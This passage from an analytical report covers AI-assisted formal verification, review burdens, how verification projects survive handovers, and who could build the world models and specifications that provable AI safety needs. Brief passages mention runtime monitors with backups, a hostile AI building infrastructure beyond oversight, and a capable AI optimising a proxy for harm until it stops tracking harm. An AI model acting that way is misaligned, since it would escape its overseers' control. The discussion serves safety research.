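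The decoder using this table is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state stands for a symbol and sets how many bits to read next. The decoder adds those bits to a starting number to get its next state. In Langley's example with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, five of them stand for the symbol B:

| State | Bits to read | Possible next states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 1 | 0–1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2–3 |
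| 2 | 2 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8–11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12–15 |

Every state can follow a B, and exactly one B state leads to it. Langley's theorem covers all tables that the function can produce, and has four parts:

- the table has the right number of states;
- each symbol has the number of states its frequency calls for;
- the next state is always one that exists, so the decoder never looks outside the table;
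- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

Several AI models could prove this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20-a-month subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code in a style that is easier to reason about.

The theorem doesn't fully determine the table. If a faulty function swapped two equally common symbols, its tables could satisfy all four parts of the theorem and still decode files wrongly. Langley also tested the function on three sample tables from the standard, which would probably catch such a mistake. The code is unpublished, so nobody else can check the proofs. The decompressor is also ten times slower than the usual program.

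Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a larger experiment. AI models translated 1,276 statements from *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook, and proved the translations correct. The models completed 97% without help. People then spent about two days proving six very hard statements, after which the models finished the rest. By the company's own estimate, people alone would have needed 2.75 person-years, or about 300 times as long, but the two days do not seem to include building the tool that generated the specifications. Textbook material is also easier to verify than an operating system.

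Verified code still takes far more resources to produce than unverified code, but the extra resources are now mostly computing. *Proof automation in a language* (Langley, 2026) describes an experimental language that requires proofs of properties such as the absence of overflow. A small program for reading and writing one part of a common data format required proving 149 conditions. Once Langley had written the specification, an AI model took about 30 minutes to get the program working. The same model could write an unverified version in Go in under 10 seconds, so the verified version took at least 180 times as long. Even without any new proofs, rechecking a medium-sized program from scratch could take hours.

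If AI cut the human time for proofs and repairs by 90% and left review unchanged, the component's total would fall from 33 person-years to about 10, and the library's from 200 to 70. Review would then make up half of the component's total and 80% of the library's. A library that already exists would save time only on repairs, about 22 person-years over two decades, and a 40% increase in review time would cancel that saving.

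### How much AI adds to review

Most of the evidence on review comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work in the title or with a label. It found 1,786 in 76 projects up to the end of July 2026. The number opened each month rose from 13 in September 2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026, then stayed close to that level. Maintainers merged only 11 (0.6%), and 14% of the contributors had said at the outset that they used AI.

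These numbers are a lower bound, since most maintainers probably reject bad contributions without using such a label. The marked pull requests were also unevenly distributed, with two projects receiving over 40% of them. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours. A pull request that a maintainer can dismiss at a glance adds little review work.

The maintainers' reasons are more worrying for proof libraries, because a proof assistant catches broken proofs but not many of the faults they cited. Maintainers complained that the code failed to build in only 42 of the pull requests. They objected much more often that a change made no sense (122), had no value (92) or broke the project's AI policy (141).

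Plausible contributions take more time to review. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, an open-source project, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The project now limits most contributors to three open pull requests, and Lamb asks for changes much more often. In one case, the requested changes improved a contribution and cut it from more than 1,200 lines to 191, but this took several rounds of expert review.

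AI reviewers haven't clearly solved this. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began to use GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. The users then handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each, or about 25% more comments in total. If review time rose by the same proportion, it would cancel more than half of the model's saving on repairs. With the AI reviewer, pull requests from people merged slightly faster, and those from automated accounts merged more slowly. Most of these accounts followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, so the second result is weak evidence about AI-written code.

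Developers' accounts are mixed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some interviewees complained of colleagues who merely passed review comments on to an AI agent. But developers surveyed in the same study reported that code authors left comments unaddressed less often than before AI.

A 40% rise in review time is plausible for a popular open library, though nobody seems to have measured this. Maintainers can avoid much of the increase by refusing contributions, as DataFusion does, but they will also turn away some good ones.

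### What each incentive leaves undone

The incentive to publish encourages new results but does little for improvements too small to publish. Klein and colleagues attribute a burst of work on seL4's security proofs in February 2011 to a paper deadline. By 2014 the team had a version of seL4's fast path for messages that took 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227. Nothing fundamental prevented a proof of the faster version, but each further re-verification brought a smaller gain. Lemmas in the AFP remain scattered for the same reason, since tidying them is too small an improvement to publish.

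A salary can pay for this kind of work, as it probably did when Mathlib's contributors cleared most of their porting notes. But work the funder didn't ask for is left undone, and so is everything else once the money stops. The seL4 developer who called re-proof a black art also said that anyone who wants a verified feature outside the team's plans has to bring enough funding. HACMS paid well for new tools but did not pay for a maintainer after 2017.

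Companies that depend on an artefact have a more durable reason to maintain the parts they use, as Amazon does with Cedar. The carmaker NIO has a similar reason, since it has sold cars with seL4 since 2024. But companies rarely have reason to start something on this scale alone. Heiser writes that an effort like seL4's "can only be justified for such a highly reusable artifact", and most of the benefit of reuse goes to others.

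Reputation in a community motivates people to do work that no employer asks of them, including most of Mathlib's reviewing. It is less effective at getting administrative chores done. The seL4 Foundation (2021) noted in its minutes that relying on volunteers' time for its endorsements was a difficulty.

AI may weaken this last incentive. Lamb used to treat the work behind a pull request as evidence that its author cared about the project, and gave a careful review in return. Some newcomers who received these reviews presumably became reviewers themselves. A pull request that AI generates from a short prompt gives no such evidence, and Lamb found the flood of them "deeply demotivating". In the study by Xu and colleagues, human contributions jumped in the first month after the AI reviewer was introduced and later fell below those in the comparison group. If fewer people learn a project by contributing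 to it, the shortage of reviewers will get worse.

None of these incentives gives people much reason to improve shared specifications. The errors in libcrux's ML-KEM specification went unreported even though both researchers and a company backed the project.

### Why some projects survived a handover

Three explanations seem plausible: users were paying, a neutral body owned the project, or the people who understood it stayed.

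| Handover | Paying users | Neutral owner | Core staff stayed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompCert, sales to AbsInt (2014) | yes | no | yes | now certified for use in aircraft |
| seL4, after CSIRO (2021) | some | yes | most | proofs extended, slowly |
| HACL*, to Cryspen (2021) | few | no | some | still in use, little new work |
| Lean, after Microsoft (2023) | no, donors | a non-profit | yes | rapid growth |
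| Archive of Formal Proofs, after retirements | no | no | enough so far | still growing, host uncertain |
| Ivory and Tower, after HACMS (2017) | none known | no | unknown | no named maintainer |
| Mizar, after its founder's death (2013) | none known | users' association | unknown | slower growth |

Paying users can't be essential, because Lean and the AFP have carried on without them, but such users do affect which work gets done. CompCert was certified because of AbsInt's customers, and donors would probably not have funded that work.

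A neutral owner looks less important still. CompCert has done well without one, and Mizar's association didn't stop its library from falling behind. The seL4 Foundation has been useful, but it is too small to maintain seL4 itself. The seL4 Foundation (2022) budgeted only about $75,000 that year for its chief executive and project coordinator. Its fees don't cover all its spending, and it forecast that its reserves would fall from about $534,000 to $380,000 over 2025 (seL4 Foundation, 2025). A neutral owner probably matters more for deciding who may contribute and on what terms, especially when the users are competitors.

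The seL4 Foundation's departure from the Linux Foundation will test this further, because the owner is changing while the staff stay. In *heads-up regarding seL4 Foundation memberships cancellations*, Andronick (2025) told the Linux Foundation that the members would not renew their memberships there for 2026. If they all join the new association and work continues as before, the choice of legal home will have mattered little.

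Staff retention best fits the record of which projects succeeded. All the clear successes kept most of the people who understood the system. Heiser's account of seL4's users suggests that this mattered because ten years of open code and documentation had not replaced such people's expertise. Most successful products built on seL4 came from close work with its creators or from companies that hired several UNSW graduates.

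This explanation is partly circular, since a project that has lost everyone who understands it has largely failed already. It is more useful to ask why the staff stayed. UNSW quickly funded seL4's team, and donors paid Lean's developers before Microsoft's support could become a problem. In both cases the money arrived before people had to take other jobs. A funder that wants its project to survive should probably arrange the next salaries first and the legal structure second. Even then, parts of the project can lapse for reasons that no owner or staff could prevent, as seL4's timing analysis did after Arm stopped publishing how long its processors' instructions take.

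This comparison rests on a biased sample, because failed projects leave fewer papers and nobody updates their websites. Klein and colleagues mention several in their survey of earlier work. In the 1970s, UCLA Secure Unix finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its implementation proofs in five person-years. The Provably Secure Operating System never completed any substantial implementation proofs. Verisoft XT set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, gave up, and demonstrated some of its techniques on a tiny substitute. Hyper-V had a rich owner and many paying users, so commercial demand was not enough to get the proof finished. Some of these teams may also have had loyal staff. Without records of who stayed and who paid, we cannot tell how often failed projects had the conditions that seem to explain seL4's survival.

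## Which structures could build the parts that provable safety lacks

Most of the projects compared above verify software or mathematics, so they offer little guidance on building world models and safety specifications. If critics are right that nobody can write adequate models or specifications, some of the parts that provable safety lacks are not worth funding.

### The missing parts

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification. Chips would not run anything else. The paper divides the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered the last two the hard ones. AI systems have since become good at both, which leaves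 the specification, the only step that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to reserve for humans.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows developers to build an AI system in any way, as long as a verifier can show that the system or its outputs meet a safety specification in a world model. The paper ranks the options for each of these three components. World models range from none (level 0) through causal models that experts have fully audited (level 3) to models proved consistent with the laws of physics (level 4). Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want (level 7). A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above out of 10, which can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people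 around it.

Together, the two papers imply a list of parts, some of which already exist:

| Part | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability and control theory | calculus and probability in Mathlib | a shared library of control theory; routine proofs that a risk stays below a limit |
| Semantics of neural networks (an exact definition of what they compute) | tools that prove limits on a network's outputs | a common definition that covers rounding on real chips |
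| Hardware models | models of ordinary processors, such as those behind seL4 and CompCert | graphics chips, sensors, timing, tampering |
| World models | engineers' own models; HASH's library on drug supply chains | reviewed models that many projects share and somebody maintains |
| Safety specifications | narrow ones, such as HACMS's rule that a helicopter stays inside an area | agreed ones for harm, acceptable risk or competing interests |
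| Checkers | five Lean kernels, two of them verified | checks fast enough for thousands of AI agents, or for a machine that must act at once |

For neural networks, the gap is between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic that chips perform. A network multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and because a chip rounds after every step, the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because 1 is too small to change the larger number. Graphics chips split a sum between many processors, so the order can vary from one run to the next. A proof about exact numbers therefore needs a safety margin for rounding, and the right margin depends on the chip.

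Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this problem by deploying ordinary code instead of neural networks. A network would learn a task, and AI tools would then extract its algorithm and rewrite it as code that is easier to verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small success, in which an automated tool turned a network that had learned to add numbers into Python code, and the researchers proved the code correct for all numbers. But addition has an obvious specification, and nobody seems to have done this for a network as large as a modern language model.

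The proposals for provable safety require more of hardware than anything in HACMS. They call for sensors that provably report the truth, and devices that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. Ideally, a proof would show that a device detects every physically possible attack. That would require a model covering all such attacks, and it is hard to see who could write one.

### What people can model and specify

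Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no internal faults of certain kinds. But according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

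Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. Measuring the starting conditions is a separate problem. Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about a million times as much.

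A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the essay called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The paper does contain that proposal, but it also describes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is fair against that system but not against the synthesizer, which needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that it won't make any sequence that matches. The synthesizer would still make a new pathogen that nobody had put on the list.

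Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so good enough models must be possible. This last argument is the weakest, because the model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, and because a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one.

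Some of the dispute is about physics. In the LessWrong comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro wrote that the known laws of physics completely describe everyday phenomena and that engineers already have formal models for their own fields. Another commenter replied that nobody has worked out how water freezes under pressure from those laws alone. Engineers mostly rely on measured approximations that hold in one setting, so world models will probably stay at level 3, where experts audit them, for a long time. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This seems less serious, because a measured approximation of a generator's behavior would survive a new theory of gravity.

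Specifying harm may be even harder than modelling the world. A commenter who likes proof-carrying code gave an example from software, where everything is in principle known. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because that would take a description of every system it might contact. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a simple measure may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable AI system optimises for it.

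Omohundro's main reply was to narrow the goal to verifying infrastructure designed for it from the start, rather than arbitrary systems. For example, people could prove that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys. Such a specification covers only the protected system's own behavior. When another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of reach, Omohundro called the problem potentially huge and had no worked-out solution for the years before all AI runs on proven systems.

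Dickson expected AI to be of little help with modelling and specification until it was superhuman, when the help would come too late. He thought AI was more likely to transform proof, and it since has, but there is much less evidence of progress on measuring the physical world. He also pointed out that a proof about a machine does not show that a particular physical machine is the one the proof describes. Tamper-resistant hardware would help, but inspectors would still have to visit the machines.

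The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but rejects it as a substitute for other AI safety work, partly because AI systems restricted in this way would lose out to unrestricted ones. That is a good reason not to rely on provable safety alone, but it does not make the narrower parts useless.

If the objections hold for open-ended settings, as they seem to, a fund for developing a general definition of harm would probably achieve little. Models of chips, sensors and common industrial equipment would be a much better investment, because they would be useful in ordinary engineering even if no highly capable AI system ever came with a safety proof.

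### A neural controller for a power grid

Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to control a large battery that keeps the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. In a greatly simplified model with one step per second:

*next x = x + u + d*

Here x is the distance from 50 hertz, u is the battery's correction and d is the disturbance from everything else. The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The model assumes that d is always between −0.1 and 0.1.

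The developers train the network to output roughly −x/2. They then use a verification tool to show that, for every x in the permitted range, the output is within 0.1 of that value, including rounding errors. The deviation is at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 after the correction and at most 0.45 after the disturbance, so a grid that starts within the limits stays within them.

It is easier for the operator to leave the network unverified and put a small verified filter behind it. The filter accepts a correction only if x + u is between −0.4 and 0.4, and otherwise uses −x/2. In both cases the next x stays within 0.5. The developers can retrain the network as often as they like without a new proof, and nobody needs a formal definition of what it computes. This works because a safe fallback is always available, which is much harder to arrange for a car on an icy road.

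Both proofs depend on the assumption about d. If a power station fails and d reaches −0.2, the verified network could let the deviation reach 0.55 and the filter could let it reach 0.6. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for such cases. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe in the model is actually safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the risk below one in a million per hour, as in the earlier blackout example, ε would have to be about one in 3.6 billion per second. To support that figure with 95% confidence from operating evidence alone, the system would have to run for about 3 million hours, or some 340 years, without the assumption failing.

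A monitor and a backup system make the problem manageable. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend software that watches for signs that the model is wrong and hands control to a trusted backup. One year without a failure of the assumption suggests that it fails at most about three times a year. The total risk would then meet the target if the backup failed at most once in 340 attempts, and about 1,000 tests without a failure would be decent evidence of that rate. But this calculation assumes the two kinds of failure are independent, and one storm could cause both.

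The specification also has a gap like the one in the sorting example. If the controller could disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency steady by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. A second clause must therefore limit disconnections. Somebody has to decide which clause takes priority in an emergency, and whether homes or factories lose power first.

| Artefact | Who could build it | Who would maintain it | Who would approve it |
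| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorems on stability and probability | mathematicians and control engineers, with AI | a community library | the library's maintainers |
| General models of generators, lines and batteries | grid operators and equipment makers | operators jointly | engineers from several operators |
| Model of this particular grid | its operator | its operator | the operator, after an outside audit |
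| Safety specification | the operator, its regulator and verification experts | a standards body | the energy regulator |
| Filter and its proof | the battery's supplier | the supplier, under contract | the operator, after several kernels have checked the proof |
| Microkernel and processor model | seL4's developers and the chip maker | the same, if somebody pays | an independent security laboratory |
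| Monitor and backup system | a second supplier | the operator | the energy regulator |

Regulators already have the authority to approve the specification for power grids. In Britain, the energy regulator, Ofgem, approves major changes to the technical rules for the electricity network. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves reliability standards written by an industry body. Neither regulator works in Lean, so their staff would need help to confirm that a formal version matches the rule they approved. Operators would also be reluctant to publish exact models of their grids because attackers could use them, so general models of equipment are the natural part to share.

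### Who might organize and pay for the work

Atlas Computing, a US non-profit, has worked on this question longer than most and has changed its approach several times. It began in October 2023 with two people and almost $1 million, according to *Announcing Atlas Computing*, and planned to build a community around Safeguarded AI. Its *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* proposes AI tools that turn ordinary language into specifications and help people compare those specifications and find unusual cases. Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham* describes a grant for such a tool. In August 2025 Atlas Computing announced that its founder, Evan Miyazono, had also joined Convergent Research, because Atlas's verification work made more sense at the scale of a focused research organization (FRO).

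Atlas Computing now plans to create new organizations by starting from a neglected problem, designing a solution and then recruiting people to carry it out (Miyazono, 2026, *Atlas Computing updates*). Under its *Incubated Founder* scheme, a founder spends six months to two years on one problem and aims to leave with a team, conditionally committed users and a first grant of around $10 million. At the earlier guess of $200,000 per person-year, that would pay for 50 person-years. The scheme's most attractive feature is that founders look for users before the large grant, since ARIA's toolkit still lacks users. But the first group of founders will work on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, so none of them is likely to build a library of world models. The scheme also leaves long-term upkeep to whatever each founder sets up.

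A new FRO could hire the mix of engineers, mathematicians and domain experts that such a library needs. Bradley and Sastry propose an FRO in *The Great Refactor* that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. Unlike a world model, their project has a countable target and a goal that few people would dispute, which is to reduce memory errors. A new FRO would also face the Lean FRO's unsolved problem of who takes over when its term ends.

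NSF, which also funded DeepSpec, offers the most money. It announced a programme called Tech Labs in December 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* described as the first mainly federal version of something like an FRO. In May 2026 NSF renamed it X-Labs and promised $1.5 billion over ten years. The NSF solicitation sets these terms:

- Teams first get up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months of preparation.
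- Those that pass a review get up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and may then apply for more.
- NSF pays only after a team has completed an agreed milestone.
- Each team must control its own budget, hiring and intellectual property, without needing a parent institution's approval.
- The work must take place in the United States.

A single lab funded at the maximum rate could spend more in two years than ARIA budgeted for all of Safeguarded AI, but the NSF program's budget would cover an average of only three such labs at a time. NSF wants platforms that are ready for private investors, which a free library of grid models might not be. It also excludes technologies that already attract substantial private money, which would probably rule out AI theorem proving. Payment by milestone is also awkward because, although a kernel can confirm that a team has finished a proof, there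 is no equally clear test of whether a model of a power station is good enough.

NSF had announced five topics by November 2026, and none of them is formal verification. The closest is AI for physical systems. Its examples, listed in University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, include new ways to feed sensor data into "digital twins", which are continuously updated simulations of real equipment. A team could propose verified models under that topic if it applied by 7 January 2027. NSF also asked the public in September to suggest more topics, so it could still add one for verification.

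A standing foundation would have no end date. The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* shows that a foundation with its own money can pay directly for a large verification project, in this case for cryptographic software used by the Ethereum blockchain. Most foundations, like seL4's, depend on fees. An endowment would be more reliable. If it could spend 4% a year, $20 million would cover the $800,000 of annual upkeep that the earlier cost model gave for a library like Mathlib. Donors may find this hard to accept, because the same $20 million could launch an FRO. An endowed foundation could also keep maintaining something that nobody uses any more.

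Buyers can direct the work towards systems that matter. The RAND Corporation's centre for AI and security is paying for a project described in Galois' *High Voltage*. Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. will each try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that protects network connections, including some in industrial control systems. Galois uses Rocq and Math, Inc. uses Lean. If they fail, they will publish where the tools fell short, which is a sensible condition for a buyer to set. The weakness is that RAND does not maintain Linux, so somebody will have to pay again when the kernel's developers change those lines.

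Governments could create more lasting demand by requiring proofs. *Provably Safe AI* proposes making it illegal to deploy highly capable AI without quantitative safety limits, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without evidence on safety. Suppliers would then have to pay for proofs and keep them current. But if governments required proofs before anyone could write adequate specifications, they would reward suppliers for proving whatever is easiest.

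A consortium lets organizations share work on something they all use. Amazon started a campaign, hosted by the Rust Foundation, to verify Rust's standard library. The library has about 35,000 functions, of which 7,500 are marked "unsafe" because the compiler cannot guarantee that they use memory correctly. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues say they believe this is the largest verification campaign reported for any software library. Teams at Amazon, KU Leuven, the University of California, San Diego, and elsewhere contribute and maintain the tools, four of which now run automatically on the code.

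In the first year of the Rust standard library verification contest, contributors wrote 725 test set-ups by hand for one tool and more than 50 proofs for another, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Even if each set-up had covered a different unsafe function, they would have covered less than a tenth of the library's unsafe functions. The contest is still the best precedent for cooperation between companies and universities on verification. Cooperation was easier because nobody wants memory errors. A consortium of AI companies would find it much harder to agree on how much risk to allow from their own products, and all its members would benefit from a lenient limit.

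### Matching structures to parts

Probability and control theory are the easiest parts to match with an organizational structure, because they are mathematics and Mathlib has shown that a community can build and maintain formalized mathematics for years. A funder could pay a few control engineers to write the missing theory and a few experts to review it. Control theory may need a repository outside Mathlib, as computer science has in CSLib. Miyazono reports that CSLib's technical lead also works for Atlas, so an outside organization can evidently supply staff without owning the library.

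Checkers need only a few very good people. The Lean FRO, independent developers and AI companies have supplied the checkers so far. A permanent foundation should probably take them over after 2028, because every user depends on them and no single user should control them.

An FRO or a government programme could write the semantics of neural networks, since the task is well defined and needs several specialists for a few years. Chip makers and AI companies would then have to update the semantics for new hardware. CompCert's definitions of C and several processors are an encouraging precedent, but processors change more slowly than AI chips. Where a filter can guarantee safety without these semantics, as in the grid example, funders could reasonably leave them for later.

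Hardware models depend on information that manufacturers often keep to themselves, as Arm now does with its instruction timings. A library community can't make manufacturers share it, but a large buyer might. If defence ministries or cloud companies bought only chips that came with a formal model, manufacturers would have a reason to write and update one. HACMS's managers hoped for a similar requirement for military software but never got it, so the approach is untested.

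There is no good precedent for world models. HASH's library came closest, but ARIA cancelled the funding round that might have turned it into a product. No project covered here has maintained a formal model of a physical system for ten years. Errors in a world model would also be harder to notice than broken proofs. A proof broken by a change to Mathlib stops compiling, but if thousands of households install solar panels, a grid model becomes wrong while every proof about it still compiles. Monitors would have to compare the model with measurements to detect such errors.

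For grids, the most promising arrangement is probably for an FRO or X-Lab to build the general equipment models with one committed operator, and for a consortium of operators to maintain them afterward. Most operators are regional monopolies, so a shared model would not help a competitor, and regulators could let them recover the small cost from customers. Drug companies and AI developers compete directly, so they would need a more neutral host. These conclusions are inferred from incentives, and a pilot with a single operator could easily prove them wrong.

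Disagreement over specifications is a different kind of problem, because more money or better engineers would not settle it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that society should ideally decide on acceptable risks through collective deliberation. None of the organizations compared here has run such a process. Aviation authorities rule on the evidence for CompCert, and June Andronick got formal verification into a draft European standard, but in both cases people already agreed on the goal.

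At a minimum, one organization should draft the specifications and another should approve them. A technical non-profit could write candidate specifications, with AI developers paying fees but having no vote, just as seL4's paying members have no automatic seat on its technical committee. A regulator would then choose between the candidates. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two specifications give different results, and a regulator can judge such cases without reading any Lean. For the battery, one specification might forbid any deviation beyond 0.5 hertz, while another allows such a deviation for ten seconds if this avoids cutting off a hospital.

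This works only where somebody has the authority to choose. An energy regulator can rule on the hospital, but no comparable body can approve a definition of harm for a general-purpose AI assistant used in almost every country. A new FRO or foundation could draft such a definition but would have no right to impose it.
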